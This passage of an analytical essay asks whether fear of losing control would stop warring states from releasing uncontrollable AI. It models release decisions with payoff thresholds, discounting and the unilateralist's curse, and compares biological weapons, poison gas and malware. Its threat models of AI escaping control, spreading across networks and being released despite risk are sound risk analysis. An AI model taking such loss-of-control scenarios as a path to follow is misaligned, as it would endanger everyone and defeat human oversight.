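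Some leaders prolong losing wars to save themselves. This shows that they will do great harm to others for their own sake, but it is weaker evidence that they would release an uncontrollable AI. Prolonging a war mostly risks other people's lives, whereas losing control of an AI could also kill the leaders and destroy whatever they hoped to keep, so only leaders who expect to die anyway would have nothing more to lose.

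A good reply to the objection is that defeat is often survivable. Neither the United States nor China is an obvious mixed regime, so on Goemans's findings in *War and Punishment* (2000), their leaders should usually have something to save by settling early. Goemans also argues that democracies prefer to withdraw quickly from wars they are not winning. Croco's *Peace at What Price?* explains decisions to prolong apparently lost wars largely by the leader's culpability for the war. A successor who did not start the war would presumably find defeat easier to bear and so have a higher C.

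The winning side can also make defeat less terrible. Suppose C is 2 for both sides. The collapsing army gets 0.25 from release and 0.1 from fighting on, so it releases. That reduces the winning side's expected payoff from 0.9 to 0.25. A settlement worth 0.3 to the loser and 0.7 to the winner is better for both. It might still fail if the loser's leaders expected to go on trial, so the terms may have to protect them as well as their country. Offering such terms also sets a bad precedent by rewarding a government for threatening to release. The theory doesn't show how often desperate leaders would accept terms, but the leaders who faced defeat in 1944 and 1945 provide some historical evidence.

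### Harm that comes after the victory

A release might win the war before anything goes wrong. Suppose each side again starts with a 50% chance of winning, and any loss of control does its harm five years after the victory. Release then raises the chance of winning to the full 80%, because any failure comes too late to affect the war. Its expected value is 0.8 minus 0.1 times the discounted value of C, so restraint needs a discounted C of at least 3. This threshold is higher than 2.2 even for leaders who care about the future as much as the present, because they have already enjoyed the victory when catastrophe comes.

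Most leaders probably care somewhat less about the future than about the present. Their discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which they multiply a cost for each year of delay. If C is 5 and the discount factor is 0.95, harm five years away counts as 5 × 0.95⁵, or 3.87, and they hold back. At 0.8 it counts as only 1.64, and they release the AI. The table gives the smallest C that restrains an evenly matched side, depending on how many years away the harm is.

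| Yearly discount factor | Harm after 1 year | Harm after 5 years | Harm after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.80 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 27.9 |

Leaders who cared only about harm that struck while they held office would have a discount factor equal to their chance of keeping office from one year to the next. A factor of 0.95 would then describe a leader with even odds of lasting more than 13 years, and a factor of 0.8, which may sound extreme, would describe one with even odds of lasting about three years.

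War shortens leaders' time horizons if it makes them more likely to lose office or die. Goemans's findings suggest that a losing war can do this, at least in mixed regimes. But the harm in this example follows a victory, so what matters is how long leaders expect to last after winning, when they are probably safer than they were during the war. A leader who fears being overthrown next month might therefore still care a good deal about a disaster five years after a victory. Leaders would also still be exposed to a worldwide loss of control after losing office.

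Fear of AI could make leaders less patient. Tan cites a 2025 model by Growiec and Prettner in which people discount the future more as existential risk rises, and so invest less in reducing that risk. Suppose leaders with a discount factor of 0.95 see a 10% chance each year that the enemy's system will destroy everything. The harm their own system might do in five years matters only if the world is still there, so their effective discount factor falls to 0.855 and a C of 5 shrinks to about 2.3. They would then release their system. Tan notes that the cancellation effect does not depend on patience, so this impatience would be another reason for fear to fail as a restraint.

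Patient leaders are not always more restrained. Suppose the enemy's technology is improving faster, so that one side's chance of winning will fall from 50% to 30% if neither side releases. If that side's leaders look only at the present, they compare release with 0.5 and hold back only if C is at least 2.2. If they look ahead, they compare it with 0.3, and C must be at least 4.2. Similarly, in the standard theory of preventive war, a declining state attacks while it is still strong because it cannot trust a rival that has grown stronger to keep today's bargain.

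The discounting objection is much weaker if the harm comes quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology expects most losses of control to emerge gradually, but a gradual process can begin on the first day. A cyber agent spreading through networks that both belligerents use could shut down the releaser's ports and hospitals before its army had gained any ground. The threshold would then be 2.2 again. A large enough catastrophe would deter impatient leaders even if it were delayed. With a C of 100 and a discount factor of 0.8, they would hold back unless the harm was more than about 15 years away. Discounting therefore weakens the claim more if leaders fear a damaged economy than if they fear human extinction.

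### How one side's mistake can end restraint

Suppose the true risk of losing control is 10%, but one side's engineers estimate it at 5%. Its leaders then put the expected value of release at 0.76 − 0.05C, so they will hold back only if C is at least 5.2. If the engineers estimate the risk at 1%, C must be at least 29.2. Overestimating the risk lowers the threshold, but by less. Doubling the estimate to 20% lowers the threshold by 1.5, while halving it to 5% raises the threshold by 3.

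With C at 4, a side that knows the true risk holds back, and a side that believes the risk is 5% releases its AI. Mutual restraint therefore requires that neither side seriously underestimate the risk. If each side independently has a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The 30% is illustrative, since only the record of deployed AI systems can show how often developers misjudge their control.

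*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem in general form. Any one of N agents can take an action that affects everyone. Each agent sees the action's true value plus a random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each agent has a chance m of mistaking it for positive, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − m)^N. For example, suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents and about 50% with four.

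The agents in this model all want what is best for everyone, and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Harm arises because the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research groups considering whether to publish a dangerous AI system, where the least risk-averse group may decide for everyone.

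The model does not fit two armies perfectly, because it assumes that the action is equally valuable whoever takes it, and each army mainly wants its own side to win. Self-interest probably makes release more likely, since it gives a state a reason to release a system even before it makes any mistake. More than two actors might also be able to release one if allies or separate military services had their own systems. If five actors each had a 30% chance of serious error, the chance that at least one would make such an error would be 83%.

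The model also assumes that the armies' errors are independent. Two armies that relied on the same testing methods might make the same mistakes. If they always erred together, the chance of any release would fall from 51% to 30%, but both armies would release their systems each time. If each released system had an independent 10% chance of escaping, the overall chance of a loss of control would be about 6% whether the armies' errors were independent or always shared.

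Bostrom and colleagues propose a correction that needs no communication between the agents. The winner of an auction has often overestimated the prize, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate of its value. Agents in the model should likewise ask what the action is worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one version, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 instead of above zero, and with four agents the threshold rises to about 1. A general could similarly reason that if the enemy has a comparable system and has not released it, its engineers may have noticed a danger that his own have missed.

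This is weaker evidence than it would be in an auction, because the enemy's system may not be ready. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that real people could usually carry out the full calculation. Their other remedies include sharing information and holding a majority vote, but neither is much use during a war. With two voters, a majority requires both, so each belligerent would have to give its enemy a veto.

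*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, argues that unilateral action has often been good. It emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support a general rule against such action. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. This is a fair objection to a broad rule of conformity, but it has less force against the use of the model here, because a society can learn from a bad leak or a failed experiment but perhaps not from an uncontrollable AI. Bostrom and colleagues also allow that another bias might offset the curse. If commanders distrust any weapon they cannot predict, as Kempkey and colleagues think possible, their excessive caution might cancel some of their engineers' excessive confidence.

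### When fear is a reason to go first

A government can misjudge the enemy's system as well as its own. If it thinks its own is safer, it may conclude that letting the enemy deploy first is the more dangerous choice. This reasoning underlies Tan's saviour premium, which grows with the severity of the catastrophe. In the earlier example, a ten-point gap in trust was enough to make a government deploy even when the prize was worth nothing. A five-point gap would still lower the prize it requires from 10 to about 4.4.

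Tan concludes that those most worried about catastrophe and about how safe their rival would be have the strongest incentive to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have each justified racing partly on the grounds that others would be less safe. Such statements also suit companies that want to race for commercial reasons, so they are limited evidence of what the three men believe and even weaker evidence about governments.

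Tan presents the premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the two have different causes. Random errors alone can produce the curse, whereas the premium arises only if a government thinks it is safer than its rival and expects the rival to act if the government itself does not. That expectation is doubtful in a war where neither side has released an AI.

In the even war, the C a side needs in order to hold back rises steeply with the chance it gives to enemy release. Suppose one side puts the risk from its own system at 10% and the risk from the enemy's at 20%, and its release would stop the enemy from releasing, perhaps by disabling the enemy's computers. If it is sure that the enemy will hold back, it needs a C of 2.2 to do the same. If it sees a 10% chance of enemy release, it needs about 3.2, and at 25% it needs 6.1. At 50%, C no longer affects the choice, and the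 side releases however terrible the catastrophe would be. Above 50%, a higher C makes release more attractive. The turning point is the risk from the side's own system divided by the risk from the enemy's, which is one half here. If the two systems seemed equally dangerous, the turning point would be certainty that the enemy will release, which is the condition for Tan's cancellation effect. If one side's release would not stop the enemy's, it would only add a second dangerous system, and there would be no premium.

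An episode that Bostrom and colleagues describe shows how war can make a person think the enemy is more likely to build a dangerous weapon. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. Fearing such a weapon, he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he still feared it, but he now thought that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and that secrecy no longer served the public. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

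A side that distrusts the enemy's engineers could warn them, which is safer than release. If the enemy believes its risk is 5% when it is really 10%, convincing evidence would reduce the C it needs from 5.2 to 2.2. The warning would have to reveal a danger without helping the enemy fix it, since a safer system would be more tempting to use. The enemy might dismiss the warning as a trick, but it could test a claim about its own system without trusting the sender.

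### When uncertainty favours waiting

Leaders may also be unsure whether their own system is safe, which can make them more careful. Tan summarises the standard economic theory of irreversible investments, in which greater uncertainty makes it more worthwhile to wait. Suppose a side thinks its risk of losing control is equally likely to be zero or 20%. With C at 2, the average risk of 10% makes release worth 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 from restraint. But a few months of testing might reveal the true risk, and the side could then release and get 0.8 if it is zero, or hold back and get 0.5 if it is 20%. Waiting is therefore worth 0.65 on average, compared with 0.52 for releasing immediately.

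Waiting is risky if the enemy might act first. In this example, a side whose enemy releases in the meantime gets a payoff close to zero, so waiting is better only if the chance of that is below about 20%. Tan thinks the fear of coming second destroys most of the value of waiting in a race to AGI. But in a model by Weeds from the same literature, two rivals both delay because the technology is uncertain enough. Tan relates an analogy with marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint until the course ahead is clear. Two armies might also wait while neither had much confidence in its system or much reason to expect the other to release.

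Leaders might also be more cautious than this calculation implies. Tan cites work in economics, including a 2009 paper by Weitzman, that justifies aggressive precaution when nobody knows how likely or how severe a catastrophe is. In the even war, a government that distrusted a reassuring estimate and planned for a 20% risk would hold back at a C of only 0.7. Whether officials would reason this way is uncertain. In a long war, the restraint may also last only until the tests look good. In the example above, the side releases half the time once it has its results, and engineers under pressure to win the war would have a strong incentive to report success.

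The objections are more serious in combination, and all three could easily apply to the same belligerent. Leaders close to defeat do not expect to last, and they strongly want to believe that their system is under control. In the example of the collapsing army, if the harm comes five years after victory, the discount factor is 0.8 and the estimated risk is 5%, restraint now requires a C of at least 24. Leaders might still rate catastrophe that far below defeat if they thought a loss of control would kill everyone, but probably not if they expected a ruined power grid that their country could eventually rebuild.

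## Biological weapons: did fear of infecting one's own side cause restraint?

The formal models depend on numbers that nobody knows for AI, such as the risk of losing control and the size of the harm. Biological weapons offer firmer evidence, because governments have built them, a few have used them, and some left records of what they expected the weapons to do. People who compare AI with biological weapons often treat it as settled that fear of infecting their own side kept armies from using them.

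Governments may also refrain from using biological weapons because they fear retaliation, respect norms against them, doubt that they work or do not have them ready. The best evidence that fear of infecting one's own side caused restraint would be a decision-maker who warned of that danger at the time and then chose not to use the weapon. Very few such statements exist, and in some cases the attacker knew of the danger and went ahead.

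### Japan's germ attacks in China

Japan used germ weapons on a larger scale than any other modern state. Shirō Ishii, an army doctor, ran the work through the secret Unit 731. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, its research centre outside Harbin, in Japanese-held Manchuria, grew to about 3,000 staff, who worked mainly on plague but also on smallpox, cholera, dysentery and other diseases. In 1939, during a border battle with the Red Army at Khalkhin Gol, Ishii's men put cholera and other bacteria into the river that supplied the Soviet troops with fresh water. In October 1940, Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infested fleas on the Chinese port of Ningbo, killing 1,554 people by one estimate.

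A raid like the one on Ningbo put few Japanese soldiers at risk, because none were in the city. The danger is greater when an army enters ground its own side has contaminated, as happened in 1942. American bombers had raided Tokyo that April and flown on to China, and Japan sent about 180,000 troops into the provinces of Zhejiang and Jiangxi to destroy the airfields there. During the campaign, Ishii's unit and a sister unit from Nanjing spread cholera, typhoid, plague and other diseases in the area. A Japanese prisoner later told Allied interrogators that more than 10,000 Japanese troops had fallen ill after overrunning a contaminated area. He said he had seen figures at the Nanjing unit's headquarters showing over 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera, and he thought the real number was higher because officers tended to play down bad news.

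The Japanese army's records make this partly credible. They list 11,812 men of the 13th Army who fell ill during the campaign, more than four times the number wounded. But a summer campaign in southern China would have made many soldiers ill anyway. The same records also show only 1,620 dead in the two Japanese armies from combat and illness together, so if 1,700 men died of disease alone, the records must leave out a great many deaths. Some later accounts also attach the same figures to an attack on the city of Changde in 1941. Japanese troops probably did catch diseases their own side had spread, but nobody can say how many.

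Most histories date the end of Japan's large field attacks to 1942, as we would expect if infections among its own troops had ended them. The timing is most of the evidence, because the army destroyed much of Unit 731's archive in August 1945. If the infections did end the attacks, the army learned from experience rather than foresight, since it had already been using germs for about three years. An army can recover from a cholera outbreak and change its policy, but it could not do that after a strict loss of control of an AI system.

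The closest case to the claim dates from March 1945, when Japanese planners proposed sending aircraft from submarines to spread disease on the American west coast. The chief of the army general staff, Yoshijirō Umezu, refused. He reportedly explained afterwards that germ warfare would turn a war between Japan and America into an endless war between humanity and bacteria, and that the world would despise Japan for it. A general on the losing side turned down a weapon partly because it would endanger everyone, which is also evidence against the view that leaders facing defeat will try anything. But this is only one case, his reasons are known from a later explanation, and shame and fear of retaliation could have led to the same decision. From 1939 to 1944 Umezu had also commanded the army to which Unit 731 belonged, and the thought of an endless war against bacteria had not stopped the germ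 attacks on China.

### Germany's ban and Britain's anthrax

In the First World War, Germany used germs against animals. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* describes a doctor, Anton Dilger, who worked for the German government with cultures of anthrax and glanders, a disease of horses, in 1915 and 1916. He worked in the United States, an ocean away from German farms, and the targets were horses and mules bound for the Allied armies.

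In the Second World War, Hitler forbade research on offensive biological weapons. Some officials wanted to do it anyway, and the physician Kurt Blome set up an institute near Posen that was meant to prepare for it, but Germany never had a usable germ weapon. Historians have speculated that Hitler disliked such weapons because he had been gassed in 1918, feared Allied retaliation, or accepted advice that nobody could keep an epidemic away from German troops. An epidemic could certainly have spread to Germany, since armies and forced labourers moved constantly between the front and the homeland. But without a clear statement of his reasons, the ban is no stronger evidence for fear of infecting his own side than for the other explanations.

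Britain came much closer to using a germ weapon. In 1942 and 1943, scientists from the research station at Porton Down exploded anthrax bombs near tethered sheep on Gruinard, a small island off north-west Scotland. The spores stayed in the soil, and the government did not declare the island safe until 1990. In 1943 anthrax broke out among livestock on the mainland opposite, apparently after a carcass washed ashore. So British officials had seen a germ weapon harm their own side, though only its farm animals.

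Fear of infecting their own side did not stop the British from developing biological weapons. Britain made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax to drop on German pastures. Early in 1944 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, told him that half a dozen heavy bombers could apparently carry enough anthrax to kill anyone found within a square mile and make the place uninhabitable. Churchill then ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States and called them a first instalment. The order was insurance in case Germany used germs first, but that summer his military planners also considered using anthrax to affect the course of the war. They concluded that a sustained attack would be impossible before about the middle of 1945. The war in Europe ended that May, before the American factory had made any anthrax, so Churchill never had to decide whether to drop the bombs,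 and he might have decided against it.

### The American programme and Nixon's decision

The United States began its biological weapons programme in 1942, after the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, recommended it to Roosevelt. The idea was controversial from the start because little was known about how predictable or effective such weapons would be. By 1959, official policy was to be ready to use chemical and biological weapons wherever they would make the armed forces more effective, with the decision to use them left to the president. The Kennedy administration withdrew that policy in January 1963 and put nothing comprehensive in its place.

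Nixon's administration reviewed biological weapons in 1969. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified papers, traces the review to public criticism fuelled by the Vietnam War. The Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, asked for the review that April because he expected more criticism. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had sent Kissinger studies arguing that germ weapons carried high risk and had little use. The president's science advisers had also recommended renouncing them.

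Officials from the departments concerned discussed the draft on 30 October. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), record one exchange about biological weapons in which the danger of disease spreading came up. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended keeping germs alongside nuclear weapons and gave Western Europe as an example of where germs might be useful. Kissinger asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared. Neither mentioned American soldiers or cities. Later, in the discussion of chemicals, Vincent McRae of the White House science office said that one advantage of a chemical that disables people is that it is not contagious.

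Most of the discussion was about whether the weapons were useful. Kissinger summed up the case against lethal germs by saying that it would take time to detect an attack, deliver a counterattack and wait for the disease to work, and that the country had nuclear weapons anyway. McRae thought the military would seldom choose germs, because of the incubation period and the uncertain human response. Vannoy said they would be highly effective against civilians, and he wanted to keep a full capability. Kissinger also remarked that the programme's low priority was a form of tacit arms control, since attention from senior officials tends to raise a programme's priority. This was restraint without a treaty, but it came from lack of interest rather than fear.

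Uncontrollability appears more prominently in the papers than in the talk. A summary by the staff of the National Security Council calls biological agents "relatively uncontrollable" and gives this as one reason why lethal germs had no clear military use, along with their unreliability, the delays, and their redundancy in an all-out nuclear exchange. The staff saw one possible exception for germs that disable without killing, which might bring an advantage in one-sided first use against an "unprepared, undefended and unsophisticated enemy" that could not escalate. This suggests that their concern about disabling germs was that an enemy might protect itself or retaliate, not that the disease might spread back to their own side.

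The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the full report sent to the Council on 10 November, gives uncertain control over the area of effect as the first argument against a lethal capability. A footnote disputes this, holding that tests so far had shown that control was possible in anything short of a strategic attack, although the weapons needed large safety zones. The officials who had studied the question most closely therefore disagreed about whether their own weapon was controllable. The group also wrote that, as far as was known, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times. That was wrong, and American investigators had questioned Ishii and his colleagues after the war and protected them from prosecution in return for their data. So the report, which preceded the best-known renunciation of biological weapons,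 took no account of the Japanese army, the one modern army that had probably been harmed by its own biological weapons.

The review's conclusion was easy to accept. The group counted eight aircraft spray devices, no missiles for delivering germs, no large stock of dry agent, and a budget of about $36 million a year, against a proposed $172 million for chemical warfare. By the time the full Council met on 18 November, biological weapons were barely in dispute, and the meeting focused on chemical weapons, according to the State Department's document collection *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The formal order of 25 November, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dropped the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and renamed the biological side a research programme.

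In public, Nixon put the emphasis elsewhere, saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. His officials had written much the same, but in private they had put more weight on political drawbacks and lack of military use. Nixon also wanted credit for the decision. Wampler quotes him as thinking that it gave "our house liberals something to think about". Concern for friendly troops may have influenced the war planners of the 1960s, as *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* holds, but it played little part in the 1969 decision.

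Congressional hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of biological agents, including anthrax and smallpox, despite the president's ban.

### The Soviet Union after the treaty

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making and stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection, which followed from a problem Vannoy had raised in 1969. He said that the United States could not find a production plant without going to look.

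The Soviet programme then grew. From 1973 the government built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons. *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present* compares the two superpowers' work on plague. Both tried to replace infected fleas with an aerosol, which causes the pneumonic form of the disease directly. The United States stopped in 1969, before it had produced significant quantities of weaponised plague. Soviet scientists succeeded and produced large amounts of a strain that resisted several drugs.

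Pneumonic plague passes from person to person in coughed droplets, so anyone using this weapon had reason to fear it. Drug resistance increased the danger by weakening the treatment Soviet doctors would have needed if the disease spread back to their own side. Ken Alibek, a senior official of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that Soviet planners reserved contagious agents for distant targets such as American cities and intended other agents for use nearer to their own troops. If so, the planners took blowback seriously and dealt with it through their choice of targets.

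Wampler suggests that Soviet leaders never believed Nixon's renunciation. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The American defensive programme also left room for offensive work. Hearings then revealed the CIA's hidden store, which would have confirmed Soviet suspicions but cannot explain how the Soviet expansion began, because that was two years earlier. A state that holds back because it fears its own weapon sends a weak signal to a rival that does not understand the fear.

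Direct experience of harm did not change Soviet policy either. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and the programme continued for more than a decade.

In support of the claim, the Soviet Union is not known to have used any of these weapons in war. The American report of November 1969 had predicted this on the grounds that Soviet vulnerabilities would weigh heavily against starting biological warfare, though that may have referred to Western retaliation as much as to spreading disease. Owning a biological weapon is very different from releasing it, because the bacteria stay in a freezer until somebody takes them out, though accidents like the one at Sverdlovsk can still happen. The difference may be much smaller for the most advanced AI, which could escape during development.

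### How attackers avoided infecting themselves

Alibek's account of Soviet targeting fits a wider pattern. Attackers who worried about infection usually found a way to make the victim more vulnerable than themselves. The difference can come from the agent, distance, or immunity.

Many of the agents that armies stored rarely or never spread from person to person. Inhaled anthrax can kill, but its victims almost never infect anyone else. The American stocks that Nixon ordered destroyed included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, and the brucellosis that the retired general wanted to spray over the Soviet Union rarely passes between people either. American specialists seem to have preferred such agents. In a discussion that included the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, one participant worried that an agent released anywhere would no longer be under control. Another replied that an epidemic depends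 on such a complicated set of circumstances that nobody could plan to reproduce one, so the military would never plan to start one.

Fear of contagion therefore influenced which agents states chose. But a state that fills its bombs with anthrax still has a biological weapon, and shared vulnerability does little to stop it from using that weapon. The main remaining danger to the user is long-lasting contamination of the ground, as at Gruinard, which matters only if the user wants to enter the area.

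Distance can also protect the attacker's own side from agents that do spread. The staff summary of October 1969 mentions wheat rust, a crop fungus whose spores travel on the wind. The United States grew plenty of wheat, but the intended targets were fields on another continent, and it replaced 16 tons of the agent every year at a cost of $800,000.

Immunity helps explain why fear of infection did not restrain the British in 1763, when Native American forces besieged Fort Pitt, in present-day Pittsburgh. Smallpox had already broken out inside the fort. In June the garrison gave two visiting Delaware envoys two blankets and a handkerchief from its smallpox hospital. Many of the British were immune because they had survived the disease as children, but far fewer of the people outside were. The next month Colonel Henry Bouquet, marching to relieve the fort, told his commander that he would try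 to infect the enemy with blankets, "taking care however not to get the disease myself". He treated the risk to himself as a reason to be careful, not as a reason to abandon the plan. Whether he carried it out is unknown. It is also unclear how far the garrison's items spread smallpox, since the disease may already have been in the region.

Fear of infecting one's own side does not restrain an attacker whose side is already infected, which is an extreme case of the desperation objection. In 1346 a Mongol army besieging Caffa, a Genoese trading port in Crimea, was dying of plague when, according to the chronicler Gabriele de' Mussi, it hurled its dead over the city walls. *Development of Effective Medical Countermeasures Against the Main Biowarfare Agents* links the attack to the epidemic that killed about a third of Europe's people, saying that those who fled the city started or worsened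 it. *Biological Warfare at the 1346 Siege of Caffa* accepts that the attack probably happened but doubts that it did much to spread the epidemic, since ships and caravans were leaving the infected region by many other routes.

### How much did fear of infection matter?

Japan's choice of victims is the best test of whether fear of infecting one's own side or fear of retaliation caused restraint. If fear of infection had been decisive, Japan should have been more willing to spread plague in California, across the Pacific, than in Zhejiang, where its own soldiers were marching. Instead, it spread plague in Zhejiang and not in California. This is consistent with fear of retaliation, because the United States could reply in kind and China could not, although California was also much harder to reach. The European cases also fit retaliation fairly well, since Britain and Germany could each have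 answered a germ attack with gas or more bombing.

Poor military value best explains the American decision, so that decision is weak evidence about the effect of fear. Suppose that releasing a biological weapon would raise a side's chance of winning an even war only from 50% to 55%, with a 10% risk of losing control. Its chance of winning without losing control would then be 0.9 × 0.55, or 49.5%, which is less than the 50% chance it has if it holds back. It would therefore hold back even if it thought a loss of control no worse than losing the war. Many governments seem to have seen biological weapons in roughly this way. They needed very little fear to hold back, so their restraint shows little about what a government would do with a weapon that promised victory.

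Norms had some effect too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germs in war, and US officials in 1969 thought that having a lethal capability would do unacceptable political damage. But Japan, which had signed the Protocol without ratifying it, used germs anyway, and the Soviet Union built its largest stockpiles in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention it had just signed. Britain's restraint is explained by its lack of readiness, and perhaps Germany's is too.

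Fear of infection therefore played a modest part in restraint. It probably helped to end Japan's field attacks and may have influenced Umezu. Its effect cannot be cleanly separated from that of poor military value, because the risk of infection also made germs less useful to commanders, who cannot plan an advance around a disease they cannot confine. In the American and British decisions, which have the fullest records, fear for their own populations did not lead any leaders to give up a germ weapon they thought would win the war.

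### Where pathogens and AI systems differ

The comparison with germs is better on some points than others, and the points do not all help the same side of the argument.

| | Pathogen | Uncontrollable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | From host to host, if the agent is contagious | From machine to machine, if the system can copy itself and find computing power |
| Recall | Impossible, though an outbreak may burn out | Impossible once copies are out of reach, with no known reason to burn out |
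| Protection for the releaser | Vaccines, drugs and masks, prepared in advance | Patches and isolated networks, which a capable system may get round |
| Distance | Oceans and quarantine slow it | Shared networks carry it almost at once |
| Earlier experience | Centuries of outbreaks and decades of tests | Limited incidents only |
| Military value | Low for a state that has nuclear weapons | Possibly decisive |

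Biological weapons most resemble uncontrollable AI in how they spread and how hard they are to recall. A small release of either can have a very large effect. American officials estimated that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles, and a copied AI system needs only suitable computers. Both can also go unnoticed at first. The staff summary of 1969 described the biological threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable", and an AI system that had escaped its operators' control might be as hard to detect. Research poses a similar problem for both. Vannoy argued that nobody could test defences against germs without having the weapons, and engineers may have to build a dangerous AI system to learn whether they can control it.

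AI looks harder than germs for its user to protect itself against, which favours restraint. A state that plans a germ attack knows which disease it will use and can vaccinate against it, while the victim has to guess. The November 1969 report found that no country had effective protection against large attacks or attacks with several agents at once, but a state that chooses the agent does not need protection that broad. In the even war, a side with a C of 4 holds back. A vaccine that spared it three-quarters of the harm would reduce C to 1, well below the threshold of 2.2, and it would release the agent. Nobody knows of a reliable protection against an AI system that can look for ways around its makers' safeguards. Distance made contagious agents tempting against far-off targets, but it would give little protection from AI when both sides use the same networks, though the side that depended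 less on computers would be less exposed.

Biology is also better understood than AI. Doctors knew how anthrax, smallpox and plague behaved in people long before armies tried to use them, and the tests on Gruinard showed roughly how far anthrax would reach. Ignorance about AI could make leaders more careful, or it could let them believe what they like. The 1969 footnote's claim that tests had shown the weapons to be controllable is a mild example of the assurances engineers might give a government about an AI system in wartime, when far more would depend on it.

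Armies chose anthrax over contagious diseases, and they could also try to build AI that is useful but cannot spread. They might keep a system off open networks, prevent it from copying itself, or give it one narrow task. This would improve safety, and it is probably the most likely effect of fear. But anthrax kills just as well without being contagious, whereas restricting an AI system makes it less useful, since much of the value of a cyber agent or an automated researcher comes from its freedom to act. A commander who was losing a war would be under steady pressure to remove the restrictions.

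The most serious difference between germ weapons and advanced AI is military value. The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons in 1969, because it had nuclear weapons to fall back on and had never found much use for germs. A government that believes advanced AI will decide the war has no such substitute, so it would take a much greater fear of catastrophe to hold it back. Governments have not faced that choice with germs, so a closer test would be a weapon that armies valued highly even though it harmed their own side.

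## Gas, malware and nuclear winter: other weapons that can harm their user

In 1915 both sides on the Western Front badly wanted a weapon that would break the trench deadlock, but poison gas released from cylinders went wherever the wind took it. Malware and nuclear weapons can also harm the side that uses them, but the speed and certainty of the harm differ. A cloud of chlorine can blow back within minutes, a computer worm can reach its makers' country within hours, and the cold that might follow a nuclear war would set in over weeks and last for years.

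### Gas in the First World War

On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders and let 170 tons of chlorine drift towards the French lines. The gas killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers, but it also harmed many of the Germans who opened the cylinders, and the infantry were so reluctant to walk into the cloud that the army failed to use the gap the gas had made. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a neighbouring army, had predicted in his diary that the enemy would copy the weapon and, because the wind there usually blows from the west, could use it far more often than Germany could.

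The British copied Germany's use of chlorine gas. At Loos, on 25 September 1915, the wind was weak and changeable, and in places the gas hung between the lines or blew back into the British trenches. According to the British official history, one gas officer refused to open his cylinders because the wind was wrong, and his division ordered him to go ahead. British gas caused about 2,600 British casualties, though only seven of them died. The British suffered more than 50,000 casualties in the whole battle, so a commander could treat those from the gas as a modest addition.

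Both armies kept using gas, but they switched mostly to artillery and mortar shells, which burst far from the troops who fired them, and gave those troops better masks. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells containing a total of 21 agents. Blowback had led the armies to improve the weapon, much as the risk of infection led later germ programmes to prefer anthrax.

Fear that the enemy would use gas first also played a part. French troops had thrown tear gas grenades in August 1914, to little effect, and American newspapers then carried false reports of a French artillery shell that released poison gas. Those reports may have encouraged Germany to develop gas. The law did little to prevent this, because the great powers' 1899 ban covered only gas projectiles, and Germany argued that cylinders were not projectiles. The ban also had exit clauses, according to a 2020 article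 from NDU Press, the publisher of the American National Defense University. For example, it lapsed as soon as a state that had not signed it joined either side.

### Why armies withheld gas in the Second World War

Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas in the Second World War but hardly used it in battle. Wind blowing the gas back onto their own troops was by then a minor concern, because shells and bombs had largely solved that problem. Historians and political scientists mainly debate how far fear of retaliation, doubts about the gas's military value, norms against its use and the habits of the armed forces explain this restraint.

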